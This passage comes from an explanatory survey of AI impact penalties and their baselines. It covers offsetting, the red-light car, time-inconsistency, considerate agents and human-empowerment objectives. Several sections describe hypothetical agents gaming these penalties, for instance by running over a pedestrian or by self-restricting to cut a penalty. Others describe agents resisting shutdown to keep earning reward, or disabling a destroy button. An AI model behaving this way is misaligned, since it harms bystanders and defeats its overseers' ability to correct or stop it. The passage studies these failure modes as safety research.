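The protection also depends on what counts as one step. Naiff and Goel note that if an agent commits to a plan covering many steps and compares the whole plan with doing nothing, it is using an initial inaction baseline for the length of the plan. Offsetting can then return within the plan. The stepwise baseline also removes the incentive for an agent to undo effects that it should undo, such as by closing a door it left open.

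### Paying for the result

Krakovna preferred to keep the initial inaction baseline and change the task reward, so that the agent earns reward for every step the task remains done instead of once for doing it. If it earns 2.5 for each step on which the vase is off the belt, and the penalty is still 2, it gains 0.5 per step by leaving the vase alone, or 10 over 20 steps. Putting the vase back as before would leave it with −2.5.

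The reasoning is that designers have to specify what an agent should do anyway, and the task here is to keep the vase whole. But the reward must be larger than the penalty at each step. At 1.5 per step, the agent would score higher by never rescuing the vase.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, identify three costs:

- States in which the task is done can still contain bad side effects. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting might also be large enough to make the agent pursue those states and ignore the damage.
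- Some tasks have no finished state, because the agent earns reward at various points along the way.
- An agent that goes on earning after it finishes has a new reason to avoid being switched off.

They also observe that a task usually has too many consequences to reward them all. In the cancer example, an AI that earns reward for every day without a tumour loses no reward if the patient dies of something else. The designer could reward every day the patient is alive, which would also remove the advantage of the poison. But then the designer has protected her by directly specifying that her life is valuable, not through the impact penalty, and the AI has a reason to resist anybody who wants to switch it off while she lives.

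A designer might instead exempt the consequences of the finished task from the penalty, so that nobody has to reward them separately. Arbital argues that this would allow too much. If the task is to paint all cars pink, the exemption would cover people noticing the colour, but also the further spread of the paint if it consists of self-replicating machines. We want to exempt only the first, and the obvious difference is that the second is bad. The article also discusses exempting only what would follow from most ways of doing the task, but suggests that this may not be right either. When an AI shuts down a nuclear plant, we would want it to release as little radioactivity as possible, even if a typical shutdown released more.

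A more modest option in the article is to list the few large consequences that people want, such as more people being alive after a cancer cure, and to penalise the rest. Human operators could also use the penalty to help find the wanted consequences, by reviewing a plan's largest predicted effects before the AI carries it out.

### Restarting the baseline

The last repair keeps a one-off reward but restarts the initial inaction baseline each time the agent earns the reward. When the agent takes the vase off the belt, the new baseline is a world where the vase is already safe and the agent does nothing from then on. Putting it back on the belt would move the world away from that baseline, so the agent leaves it alone.

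Krakovna suggested this for tasks with infrequent rewards and no smaller rewards for partial progress. If the agent received a reward at every step, the baseline would restart at every step and become the stepwise baseline again. Even with infrequent rewards, the designer needs inaction rollouts at each restart and at the end of the episode to detect delayed harm.

Those rollouts wouldn't detect the poisoning. When the agent removes the tumour and earns its reward, the patient dies of poison in the rollout on the same day that she dies of cancer in the old baseline. The new baseline then begins with the poison already in her body.

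A restart can also remove an agent's reason to repair its own mistakes. Suppose the robot that locked the door finishes its task and earns its reward before the room fills with smoke. If a rollout predicts the fire, the robot might be penalised for the danger when it locks the door. Afterwards the locked door is part of the baseline, in which the person inside dies, so the robot incurs no further penalty for leaving the door locked.

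## The car and the pedestrian: a killing completed by doing nothing

After locking the door, the robot only had to wait for the danger it had created to kill somebody. Krakovna describes a car in a similar position in a post she published as Vika. The car earns a reward for driving along a straight road from A to B. Once it has accelerated, it keeps rolling at a constant speed without further action. The light ahead is red, and a pedestrian is crossing the road.

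The example has six states. The car starts at A ($s_0$) and accelerates ($s_1$). If it then does nothing, it runs the red light, hits the pedestrian ($s_2$) and rolls on to B ($s_3$). To avoid hitting him, it has to brake ($s_4$) and then accelerate again ($s_5$).

Krakovna gives no numbers, but we can borrow those of the ten-goal example. Suppose six of the car's ten auxiliary goals depend on the pedestrian, the inaction rollouts reach far enough to include the collision, and the car's own position doesn't affect any of the goals. The stepwise baseline then gives these penalties:

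| Move | If the car did nothing instead | Absolute penalty | Loss-only penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_0$ to $s_1$: accelerates | he lives | 6 | 6 |
| $s_1$ to $s_2$: does nothing and hits him | he dies | 0 | 0 |
| $s_2$ to $s_3$: rolls on to B | he is already dead | 0 | 0 |
| $s_1$ to $s_4$: brakes | he dies | 6 | 0 |
| $s_4$ to $s_5$: accelerates after he has crossed | he lives | 0 | 0 |

Running the light incurs a total penalty of 6. Stopping incurs 12 under an absolute penalty and 6 under a loss-only penalty, and the car also gets to B later.

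No penalty weight can fix this. Let $r$ be the reward for reaching B, $r'$ the slightly smaller value of reaching it later, and $\beta$ the weight. With the absolute penalty, staying parked is worth 0, running the light is worth $r - 6\beta$ and stopping for the pedestrian is worth $r' - 12\beta$. Stopping is always worth less than running the light, so the car never chooses it. If $\beta$ is above $r/6$, the car never leaves A, and if $\beta$ is below that, the car leaves and runs the pedestrian over. This is an example of the jump Lindner and colleagues warn about, where a designer who lowers the weight little by little may go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that behaves unsafely.

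The initial inaction baseline compares every state with one in which the car is parked and the pedestrian is alive. Hitting him adds a penalty of 6 at $s_2$ and another 6 at $s_3$, while stopping adds no penalty for the pedestrian. Stopping is the best choice when $12\beta$ exceeds $r - r'$, the small loss from arriving late.

On Foot's account, the car is the agent of this death because it started the sequence that led to it. The stepwise baseline in effect applies Donagan's test to each step separately. By the time the car reaches the light, the pedestrian will die if the car does nothing, so the measure treats the killing as letting die and scores the collision 0, just as it would if somebody else had set the car rolling.

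The car incurs a penalty of 6 for accelerating whether or not it then brakes in time, so the penalty is for endangering the pedestrian, and killing him adds nothing to it. The penalty also depends on the car foreseeing the danger. If it estimates only a 1% chance that somebody will be crossing, the penalty for accelerating is about 0.06. If somebody does step out, the absolute penalty is still 0 for hitting him and 6 for braking.

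### Braking as a way of undoing

Krakovna and colleagues give a household example of the problem in their paper on future tasks. An agent opens the front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase inside the house. The stepwise baseline with rollouts penalises the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, and after that the agent has no reason to close the door. The researchers therefore recommend comparing with inaction since the start of the episode, although the earlier experiments with the conveyor belt had favoured the stepwise baseline.

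The two recommendations conflict because closing the door, braking for the pedestrian and putting a rescued vase back on the belt all undo something the agent did earlier, and neither baseline distinguishes between them. Krakovna distinguishes between them by looking at the task. The agent takes the vase off the belt to keep it whole, but it opens the door only as a means of getting to the store.

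Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph, a diagram of which events bring about which others, to identify the purpose. The agent would not be allowed to undo anything that follows from the goal state, but could undo its other effects. A cured patient's survival follows from the cure, so the agent mustn't reverse it. The danger to the pedestrian doesn't follow from arriving at B, so the car may brake. This method requires an accurate graph and a task with a definite goal state, and the researchers leave tasks without one as an open problem.

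### A trap that takes five steps

Accelerating is costly in the car example only because of the inaction rollouts, as with the slow poison in the tea.

Suppose an agent sets a trap that will kill the woman with the door codes in five steps. Without rollouts, AUP makes the same mistake as it did with the off switch. It scores each of the six goals that depend on her as if the agent would disarm the trap at the next step. If disarming takes one step, and each step of delay multiplies a score by 0.996, those six scores each fall from 1 to 0.996, so the total penalty is 0.024 instead of 6. The agent can then do nothing until the trap kills her, with no further penalty.

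An early rescue also gets a small penalty. If somebody else set the trap, disarming it now instead of at the next step also raises six goals from 0.996 to 1, so the absolute penalty is again 0.024. If the agent waits until the last possible moment, when she would die if it did nothing, the penalty for the rescue is the full 6. The one-step comparison therefore almost removes AUP's bias against early rescues, but it also gives slow killings almost no penalty.

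With inaction rollouts, the pedestrian is dead in one branch and alive in the other whether the agent sets the trap or disarms somebody else's, so both actions receive a penalty of 6. The designer can't choose a rollout that penalizes the slow killing without also penalizing the early rescue.

The length of the rollout also matters. Turner and colleagues compared the two branches at a single later time step, which is simple to compute but misses anything that happens afterwards, so an agent could escape the penalty by setting a trap with a longer delay. The weighted average that Krakovna and colleagues use for relative reachability has no cut-off, but it gives later deaths less weight. With $\gamma = 0.996$, the penalty is about 5.9 for the five-step trap and about 0.11 for a trap that takes a thousand steps.

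### Setting off with a plan to stop

An inaction rollout assumes that the agent never acts again. Lindner and colleagues point out that, under this assumption, an agent can jump but can't plan its landing. Similarly, a car that leaves A incurs the same penalty of 6 whether its policy is to stop at the light or to run it. The paper proposes using a different policy, such as the agent's current one, for what follows the agent's action, and keeping inaction for the baseline.

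Combined with a loss-only penalty, this seems to solve the red-light problem. If the car sets off with a plan to brake, the pedestrian lives in both branches, so accelerating incurs no penalty. Braking also incurs no penalty, because it only produces a gain. A car that sets off with a plan to run the light incurs a penalty of 6.

Once the car is moving, hitting the pedestrian is still the default outcome, so the penalty for it is still 0, and the car gets to B sooner by not braking. If the car chooses again at each step, it will drop its plan to brake, which was what kept the penalty for leaving A at 0. If it can predict this while it is still at A, its actual policy is to run the light, and leaving is penalized after all. It would do better if it could wire its brakes to the traffic light before leaving, so that it had to stop.

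An agent that would benefit from restricting its later self in this way is time-inconsistent. Stuart Armstrong replied to Krakovna's post that the stepwise penalty has this defect, and he built a small grid world to demonstrate it for attainable utility. A robot earns a reward for standing on a blue button for the first time. Its only auxiliary goal pays $p$ for standing on a red button. If the robot moves from $n$ steps away from the red button to $m$ steps away, its penalty is

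$$p\,\big|\gamma^n - \gamma^m\big|.$$

The robot starts 7 steps from the red button. The direct route to the blue button takes 8 steps and brings the robot within 3 steps of the red button before it moves away again. The total penalty for this route is $2p(\gamma^3 - \gamma^7)$. A 46-step detour stays further from the red button, but moving that far away has a penalty too.

Armstrong then lets the robot block itself, as a free action, from moving south for more than 30 turns. The red button lies to the south, so the robot can't reach it from any position until the block ends. The block incurs a single penalty of $p(\gamma^7 - \gamma^{n+3})$, where $n$ is now the number of turns it lasts, and the robot can then walk past the red button without further penalties. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a block of 31 turns, the penalty is about $0.45p$ for blocking and walking, compared with $0.50p$ for just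 walking. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a block that long would add more penalty than it removed. Oddly, the robot had no reason to go south anyway, so it gives up only actions that it would have taken in the imaginary branches of the comparison.

In *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* (2020), Stuart Armstrong considered two explanations for the inconsistency. One was that the stepwise baseline restarts every turn. The other was that measures like attainable utility depend on the best the agent could do with all its available actions, which gives the agent a reason to change what those actions are. He concluded that the second is correct, so switching to another baseline wouldn't remove the problem.

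A penalty that didn't depend on the agent's possible actions would avoid this problem, but only technically. We can describe a robot that can't go south as having fewer actions, or as being in a state where trying to go south has no effect. Under the second description, the robot's set of actions never changes, so it counts as consistent, but it might still steer itself into that state.

This is a problem for the pedestrian because he affects the penalty only through the six goals that depend on him. Suppose the car could permanently give up those goals before leaving A. It would receive a one-time penalty of 6, and could then accelerate and brake without the penalty of 12 that stopping would otherwise add. But it could also run over him, and anyone else who affected only those goals, without further penalty.

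### Roads where doing nothing is a crash

Doing nothing at the red light is dangerous because of what the car did a moment earlier, but in other situations doing nothing is dangerous nearly all the time. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where the default outcome of doing nothing at any point is a crash. An agent driving the car would therefore not be penalized for spilling coffee in it.

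The same argument applies if we replace the coffee with a passenger. If the rollouts continue until the crash, she dies in both branches, so killing her a few seconds earlier adds almost nothing to the penalty. The rollouts cause this failure, but the designer needs them to detect the trap. A one-step comparison would usually give the killing a penalty close to the full 6, because an agent pursuing a goal that needs her would take the wheel again at the next step.

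Lindner and colleagues consider this particularly serious for the stepwise baseline, but the initial inaction baseline isn't always safe either. If an agent takes over a moving car from a human just before the red light, the pedestrian also dies in the baseline, where the agent does nothing after the handover, so the penalty for hitting him is 0. The researchers say designers must solve this problem before using impact penalties for tasks that require continuous control.

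It's also strange to describe ordinary driving as a departure from doing nothing. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that if inaction means falling asleep at the wheel, then every other driver on the road is constantly having a huge effect on you by staying awake. If they all fell asleep, there would be accidents everywhere and you would be stuck in an enormous traffic jam.

One reply was to use a baseline in which drivers never left their garages. But the roads are then always empty in the baseline, so every other driver counts as affecting you by preventing you from driving at 120 miles an hour. It is also unclear when a person's inaction should begin, since people have no obvious equivalent of a grid-world agent's first time step.

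### Choosing another default

Researchers disagree about what a baseline should represent. Lindner and colleagues think it should represent a safe policy, one that doesn't harm the environment or the agent. Krakovna and colleagues, and Krakovna in her reply to Shimi, think it should represent only what happens by default, reasoning that the agent doesn't cause it.

This reason is sound for a car that has done nothing since it was parked, but not for the stepwise baseline at the red light, where the default outcome is a death the agent caused one step earlier. Krakovna and colleagues' preference for the initial inaction baseline fits their reasoning, but it doesn't resolve the case where the agent is handed control of a car already moving at speed. Most people would still blame a driver who took the wheel and made no attempt to brake.

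The table gives the absolute penalty for hitting the pedestrian at the moment when the car could still brake. In the last three rows, the car compares each step with the alternative default, which is to stop at red lights.

| Default | The car set off from A | The car took over at speed | What people must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing for this step | 0 | 0 | a no-op |
| Doing nothing since the start | 6 | 0 | a no-op and a suitable task reward |
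| A safe driving policy | 6 | 6 | expert knowledge of driving |
| A simple trained policy | 6 | 6 | training in which it learns to stop |
| What people expected | 6 | 6 | a model of their expectations |

Krakovna favours the second row, with a task reward for lasting results so that the agent doesn't undo them. This is difficult in practice because the baseline changes over time, so the agent has to know how many steps have passed since the start to calculate the penalty. Standard learning methods work best when the current state contains everything relevant. She suggests either picking one baseline state at random from the initial inaction rollout or calculating a single penalty at the start by comparing the agent's whole policy with doing nothing.

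A single penalty at A would give 0 to a plan that stops for the pedestrian and 6 to one that doesn't. But this penalty requires a model of everything the agent might do, while an ordinary inaction rollout only requires a model of what happens when the agent does nothing. The penalty also works only if the agent keeps to its plan. Once the car has left A, no penalty depends on whether it brakes, so a car that reconsidered its plan would again run the light.

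Comparison with the start also has a weakness over long periods. Lindner and colleagues observe that many real environments are so sensitive to small disturbances that a world where the agent acted will soon look nothing like one where it didn't. After a year of driving, the car will have changed the timing of many other journeys, and different people will have had accidents. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing probabilities instead of individual histories. If a stranger's chance of dying is the same whether the car drives or stays parked, his death in one simulated history wouldn't count against the car. They knew of no impact measure that had implemented this idea.

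A safe driving policy handles both versions of the red light, and it would also make spilling coffee on the winding road costly again. Krakovna and colleagues mention following the road as a better default than a no-op, but they note that it is difficult to define such a default without reference to the task. Lindner and colleagues say that experts could design one, though this takes time and isn't always feasible. (Formal definitions of harm often require a default action too, so they inherit this choice.)

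The designer of a safe default also has to decide how much the default policy should do for other people. A policy that brakes for everyone would brake for somebody who had been pushed into the road, so the penalty for hitting him would be 6 even though another person put him in danger. That is probably what we want from a driver. But if the policy would also stop to help an injured stranger at the roadside, driving past him would be penalized as a deviation. The baseline would then include a duty to aid, and how demanding that duty is would depend entirely on the expert who wrote the policy.

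Turner proposed using a deliberately simple trained policy as the baseline, which would leave less to write by hand. He described AUP with such a baseline as improving on the simple policy. But the baseline's value depends on what the policy learned. A policy rewarded only for reaching B would run the light itself, so the penalty for hitting the pedestrian would again be 0. With an absolute penalty, the agent would also be penalized for saving anyone the simple policy would have failed to save.

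Shah's alternative is to compare what an agent does with what people expected it to do. People expect other drivers to stay awake, so normal driving has almost no impact, while a driver who falls asleep and causes a crash has a large one. By this standard, a car that runs over a pedestrian scores 6 and one that stops at the light scores 0. The robot lifeguard that lets a swimmer drown also scores 6, because the pool bought it to save people. Of the defaults considered here, this one comes closest to how people talk about drivers and lifeguards, whose failure to act can count as doing something terrible.

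But Shah offered it as an account of what people find impactful, and he agreed there is no clear way to turn it into code. People's expectations are subjective and hard to elicit. They may not even be well defined, since somebody can be surprised by a friend's behaviour and still feel they should have seen it coming. Expectations can also adapt to bad conduct. If everyone in a town knows that a robot car runs red lights, its next collision is roughly what they expected, so the penalty for it shrinks.

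Lindner and colleagues also suggest that the agent treat a high penalty as a signal to ask its designer for feedback, especially when the penalty conflicts with the task reward. The designer then has to judge less in advance, but this works only if the penalty is high when feedback is needed. For example, with the stepwise no-op baseline and an absolute penalty, the car approaching the red light would ask for permission to brake.

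## The factory key: measuring other people's abilities instead of the agent's

A better default changes what the penalty compares an outcome with, but AUP still adds up changes in the agent's own ability to achieve its auxiliary goals. The pedestrian therefore counts only if he is useful to the car. An alternative is to measure what the pedestrian can still do.

Turner considered measuring other people's abilities when he introduced AUP in 2018. He started from the idea that a bad impact is a decrease in humanity's ability to achieve its goals. But calculating what people could achieve is complicated, while an agent that plans ahead already estimates what it could achieve. He also thought that measuring the agent's abilities led to better behaviour, and the off-switch example may show why. When a robot hides from its supervisor, its own abilities rise sharply, while the supervisor can still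 do almost everything she could before.

The agent's abilities are a reasonable proxy for people's when the two rise and fall together. If a robot burns down a factory, neither the robot nor the workers can make widgets there. The proxy fails when the harm is too far away to affect the agent's options, as Turner granted with his example of vases on the other side of the planet. It can also fail when the harm is nearby. A robot that doesn't need a wheelchair may lose no abilities by breaking somebody else's.

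### Stopping power or preventing damage

In the thread under Vika's post, Turner said that impact measures have at least two purposes, stopping an agent from gaining power and preventing ordinary side effects. He worked mainly on the first because he thought the second was hopeless without it, at least for an agent more capable than people. In his view, an agent that hasn't been given an evil goal has a reason to hurt people only when this makes it better able to achieve its goals, so a penalty that cancels that gain removes the reason.

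A measure meant to limit an agent's power has little reason to penalise letting people die, since a robot that watches a stranger drown is no more powerful afterwards. It has little reason to penalise some killings either. It should stop a robot from killing a guard to get into a storeroom, but a robot that carelessly reverses over a man asleep in the car park gains no power by doing so. So a measure could do everything Turner most wanted and still not distinguish Smith, who drowns his cousin, from Jones, who watches his cousin drown.

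Holtman's question about driving over a human, some pigeons or some cats concerns ordinary damage. He pointed out that people have very particular ideas about the value of these lives and would expect an agent's impact measure to reflect them. Under AUP, the relative values depend on the agent's goals. Suppose three of a robot's ten goals depend on a warehouse cat that keeps mice away from the robot's cables, and none depends on a visitor. Killing the cat then has an impact score of 3, and killing the visitor has a score of 0.

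Holtman agreed that agents tend to seek power, but he expected catastrophes to come from two or more power-seekers with different aims sharing an environment, so he wanted models with at least two players. Turner replied that an AI shouldn't need to keep track of other people's power, because the simplest workable design just doesn't gain much power for itself. Holtman answered that the designers might need such a model even if the AI didn't. He had defined a safety property about who controls whom, and he could state it only by adding things to the model that the agent's reward function never used.

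### A share in other people's rewards

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, put other people's prospects directly into the agent's reward. In their basic setting, the agent works alone until it finishes its task, and then others use the same environment. The agent may not know who they are or what they want, but it has a list of possibilities. Each possibility is a value function $V$, which gives the total future reward that somebody can expect from any given state, and $P(V)$ is its probability. On the step that ends the task in state $s'$, the agent receives

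$$\alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_{V} P(V)\,V(s').$$

On every earlier step it receives only $\alpha_1 r_1$, where $r_1$ is the reward for its own task. The researchers call $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ caring coefficients. The agent ignores everyone else if $\alpha_2$ is 0 and ignores its own task if $\alpha_1$ is 0.

The sum resembles the future-task reward that Krakovna and colleagues proposed, but their version measures what the agent itself could do next. A tall robot that puts all the mugs on the top shelf can still reach them, but a child can't. *Be Considerate* also uses the reward people will actually get, given their habits, rather than the most they could get, so a ladder that nobody would use adds nothing to the sum.

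The researchers tested the idea in Craft World, a grid where agents collect tools and materials to make things. To make a box, an agent needs wood, a hammer and access to a factory, and there is only one factory key. Each step reduces an agent's reward by 1. In one experiment, a caring agent and another agent are in the world at the same time, and both need to make a box and leave. The other agent follows fixed rules, and if it can't get the key, it waits by the place where the key should be. The caring agent receives its own reward plus $\alpha_2$ times the other agent's reward.

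| Weight on the other agent ($\alpha_2$) | What the caring agent does | Its own reward | The other agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | lets the other agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The two thresholds follow from the rewards. Returning the key lowers the caring agent's reward by 1 and raises the other agent's by 90, so it is worthwhile once $\alpha_2$ exceeds 1/90. Letting the other agent go first lowers the caring agent's reward by 8 and raises the other agent's by 8, so $\alpha_2$ has to exceed 1.

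Most people would also see a difference between walking off with the only key and declining to let somebody go first. The formula distinguishes the two only by how much is lost and gained. Suppose a stranger had dropped the key in a ditch, and the caring agent could put it back by taking one extra step. The threshold would again be 1/90, even though the agent had done nothing to lock anybody out.

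AUP would give the agent no reason to return the key. It might even penalise the agent for doing so if getting into the factory were one of the auxiliary goals, because giving up the key would slightly lower the agent's own abilities.

In another experiment, the second agent arrived only after the caring agent had left, and the caring agent could also leave extra wood and a hammer for it at the factory. As $\alpha_2$ rose, the caring agent went from taking the key away to returning it, and then to carrying materials and leaving the key near the door where the next agent would enter. At high weights, it made sacrifices in which it gave up at least as much reward as the next agent gained. The combined reward was highest at an intermediate weight.

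### A fence around the garden

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also gave the agent a separate weight for each person it might affect. In their example, three agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses a garden. The garden's owner loses 20 whenever someone walks through it. The acting agent gives equal weight to itself and to a third agent, a passer-by, and the researchers varied its weight on the owner:

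- At 0, the agent walks through the garden.
- At 1, it takes a longer path around the garden.
- At 10, it also builds a fence at a cost of 50, which forces the passer-by to take the longer path too.

The agent uses the same weight to decide whether to avoid doing harm itself, by taking the detour, and whether to prevent somebody else from doing harm, by building the fence. If the passer-by would otherwise cross the garden once, the fence saves the owner 20. At a weight of 1, this is less than the 50 the agent loses by building the fence, but at a weight of 10 it counts as 200, so the agent builds it. Any agent that cares about outcomes in this way will start policing other people once it cares enough about the victim.

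This interference differs from taking a diner's sushi off the conveyor belt. An agent that receives a share of the diner's reward has a reason to let him eat, because the meal is good for him. Measuring other people's rewards therefore provides the information needed to tell a meal from a death. But the agent may still stop someone from doing what he wants if that would hurt a person the agent gives more weight.

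### Counting only losses from the start

The plain formula encourages an agent to help people as well as not to harm them. For designers who only want to prevent harm, the researchers offer a version that gives no credit for making anyone better off than they were at the start. The sum becomes

$$\sum_{V} P(V)\,\min\big(V(s'),\,V(s_0)\big),$$

where $s_0$ is the initial state.

In a small example, several agents enter a grid at different points, and each wants to play with a doll and leave it somewhere for the next one. With the plain formula, the agent leaves the doll close to most of the others. With a worst-case version, which counts only the lowest value, it leaves the doll where the furthest agent's walk is as short as possible. With the loss-only version, it leaves the doll where it found it, because moving it would make things worse for one of the others.

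Both the plain formula and the loss-only version treat causing a death the same as allowing one. Suppose the only other person is a woman who can expect a future reward of 10 if she is going to live and 0 if she is dead or certain to die. All the weights are 1. The last two columns give the agent's extra reward, so higher numbers are better for the agent.

| What happens | Her prospects at the start | Her prospects at the end | Plain formula | Loss-only formula |
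|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent kills her | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A branch falls on her and the agent lets her die | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A branch falls on her and the agent saves her | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| She is already fatally ill and the agent lets her die | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| She is already fatally ill and the agent cures her | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Under the plain formula, the agent loses 10 if it kills her rather than leaving her alone, and also loses 10 if it lets her die rather than saving her. The loss-only formula gives the same result for the branch. It compares her death with the initial state, when nobody could have predicted the accident, so the agent loses out even though the death was natural.

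The two formulas differ only when she was already doomed at the start, in which case the loss-only formula gives the agent no reward for curing her. The reward depends on when the danger became foreseeable, not on who caused it. If someone switched the agent on just after the branch cracked, with her trapped underneath, saving her would earn nothing either. The agent could also kill her after curing her without losing any reward, since she would be no worse off than at the start.

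The initial state was a deliberately simple choice of baseline. If the formula instead compared her prospects with what they would be had the agent done nothing, the agent would lose 10 by killing her and nothing by leaving her under the branch. Unlike an AUP agent, it would have no reason to avoid rescuing her. It would also lose reward for killing the storeroom guard or a stranger on the other side of the planet, as long as its model included them, because their prospects would fall. But it would still have the other problems of inaction baselines, as in the case of the car that has already set off towards the pedestrian.

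Somebody also has to supply the value functions. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues don't try to say how an agent would acquire a realistic set, and they note that different people's rewards may be on very different scales. They also warn that the loss-only version may still let an agent do harm and then do just enough good to offset it. This could happen if one value function combines several people's interests, because one person's gain could then cancel out another's loss.

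Another loophole is that the agent may do better by never finishing if the term for other people is negative, because it receives that term only when it finishes. The researchers prove that the agent will finish if it doesn't discount future rewards, every step of its own task has a negative reward, and it always has some way to finish.

*Be Considerate* describes empathic Q-learning, a method Bart Bussmann and colleagues proposed in 2019 that avoids collecting everyone's value functions. The agent estimates how well another agent will do by calculating what its own reward would be if the two swapped positions, then chooses actions using a weighted sum of both values. This works only if the two share at least some goals. For example, a robot that doesn't breathe would calculate that a person in a smoke-filled room is fine, because the smoke wouldn't reduce its own reward.

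### Human power as the objective

Some recent work drops the separate task reward and makes people's abilities the agent's whole objective. It builds on empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005. Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's choice of actions can determine what happens next. Someone who can reliably bring about either of two outcomes has one bit of empowerment.

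Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, develop a related measure based on goals. They write $C_h^g(s)$ for the probability that person $h$ will achieve goal $g$ from state $s$, discounted for delay. They call it a hybrid of reachability and attainable utility, but it belongs to the person and not the robot. A person's power is then

$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_h^g(s)^{\zeta}.$$

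They suggest setting $\zeta$ to 2, which favours reliable outcomes. A choice between two certain outcomes is worth one bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible results at 50% each, is worth none. The power of everyone together is

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)},$$

where a larger $\xi$ gives more protection to the people with the least power. A final formula combines $P$ over future times and uncertain outcomes into a single long-term score $L$. The robot tends to choose actions that lead to states with higher $L$, but doesn't always take the top-scoring one, in case the measure is wrong.

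This objective has no baseline. We can infer that it doesn't distinguish causing harm from withholding help, because two actions that lead to the same state get the same score. In the earlier example of two robots outside smoke-filled rooms, where one robot had locked the door, both would have the same reason to open it.

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), an earlier paper, shows the helpful side of this in an experiment with a robot and a human in a small grid world. A locked door separated the human from part of the grid. The robot didn't know where the human wanted to go, so every open square counted as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way. An impact penalty would give it no reason to do this, since it hadn't locked the door. But the robot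 had no task of its own, so the experiment doesn't show how much it would give up to help.

The lack of a baseline also means that the score doesn't distinguish withholding a tool from confiscating it, apart from the effect on the person's trust in the robot. Heitzig and Potham expect the robot to give people the means to harm themselves only if it believes they most probably won't use them that way. They reason that a dangerous tool increases someone's power now but might greatly reduce it later. By the same reasoning, a robot that wouldn't hand a man a ladder because he might fall would also have a reason to take away a ladder he already owned, since he ends up without one either way. But most people think confiscating something requires a much better reason than not providing it.

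The measure's protection for the weakest doesn't prevent a robot from sacrificing one person for others either. With $\xi = 1$, no increase in the power of one other person who has one bit can make up for taking away someone's last bit. But Foot's judge can save five hostages by having an innocent man executed. Suppose each of the six has one bit of power while alive and none when dead. If the judge frames the man, the sum inside the logarithm is 3.5 and $P$ is about −1.8. If he refuses, the sum is 5.5 and $P$ is about −2.5. Framing the man scores higher whatever the value of $\xi$, because it leaves fewer people with no power.

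The sum should also keep counting people after they die. Suppose one person has three bits and another has one. With $\xi = 1$, $P$ is about 0.7. If the weaker person dies and is still counted, with zero bits, $P$ falls to about −0.2. But if the robot's model drops people when they die, $P$ rises to 3, so the robot would have a reason to kill the weaker person. The formula as written avoids this by using a fixed set of people, but real populations change as people are born and die. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that questions about population ethics and who counts as human are likely to arise.

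They also mention using $L$ as a constraint on some other task, for instance by requiring that it never fall below its initial level. This would bring back the starting state as a baseline. They warn that this constraint might be impossible to satisfy. An unexpected natural death could make it so, if nothing the robot did could restore the lost power.

Measuring people's power also weakens the protection for the off switch. In a simple model with one human, a pause button and a destroy button, Heitzig and Potham find that the robot would usually let the human pause it but would disable the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently remove its help. It might disable the pause button too if people relied heavily enough on its help. They add that a robot might gain more power for itself than for anyone else while helping people, for example by making discoveries that only it can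 understand. AUP's penalty on gains would count that increase, but this objective doesn't measure it.

### The bystander's loss

A robot that works for one person may reduce somebody else's power without obviously harming anyone. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager. Her colleagues may still get a room sometimes, but their choices have less influence on whether they do.

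The researchers measure this as the bystander's empowerment under a reference assistant, minus their empowerment under the actual one:

$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A).$$

Here $\pi_A$ is the actual assistant's policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, and $J_B$ is the sum of the bystander's empowerment over time, with later steps weighted less. If $D_B$ is positive, the assistant has disempowered the bystander.

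They tested assistants in grid worlds containing a user, a bystander and movable boxes that can block their paths. The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the randomly generated worlds, depending on the conditions. The rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective, even when the layouts stayed the same. More capable assistants didn't always disempower the bystander more often.

The reference assistant is a baseline, so it determines whether withholding help counts. One possible reference is an assistant that acts at random. Suppose the bystander's total empowerment is 2 if their path stays clear and 0 if it stays blocked. Suppose also that with a random assistant, the total averages 1.8 when the path starts clear and 0.4 when it starts blocked, because the assistant sometimes moves a box. These hypothetical figures give the following values of $D_B$:

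| What the actual assistant does | Reference does nothing | Reference acts at random | Reference keeps paths clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks a clear path | 2 | 1.8 | 2 |
| Leaves a blocked path blocked | 0 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Clears a blocked path | −2 | −1.6 | 0 |

If the reference is an assistant that does nothing, only blocking the path counts as disempowerment. If the reference is an assistant that acts at random, failing to clear the path also counts a little, because a random assistant would sometimes have cleared it by accident. If the reference is an assistant that keeps everyone's path clear, leaving the box in the path counts exactly as much as putting it there.

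## Two treatments with the same survival rate: comparing with a default action

Measuring a person's prospects instead of the agent's doesn't help when two actions give that person the same chance of survival. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, describe two treatments for a disease that kills half of all untreated patients:

- Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, whose disease takes its usual course.
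- Treatment 2 cures 80% of patients and kills the other 20% through an unforeseeable allergic reaction.

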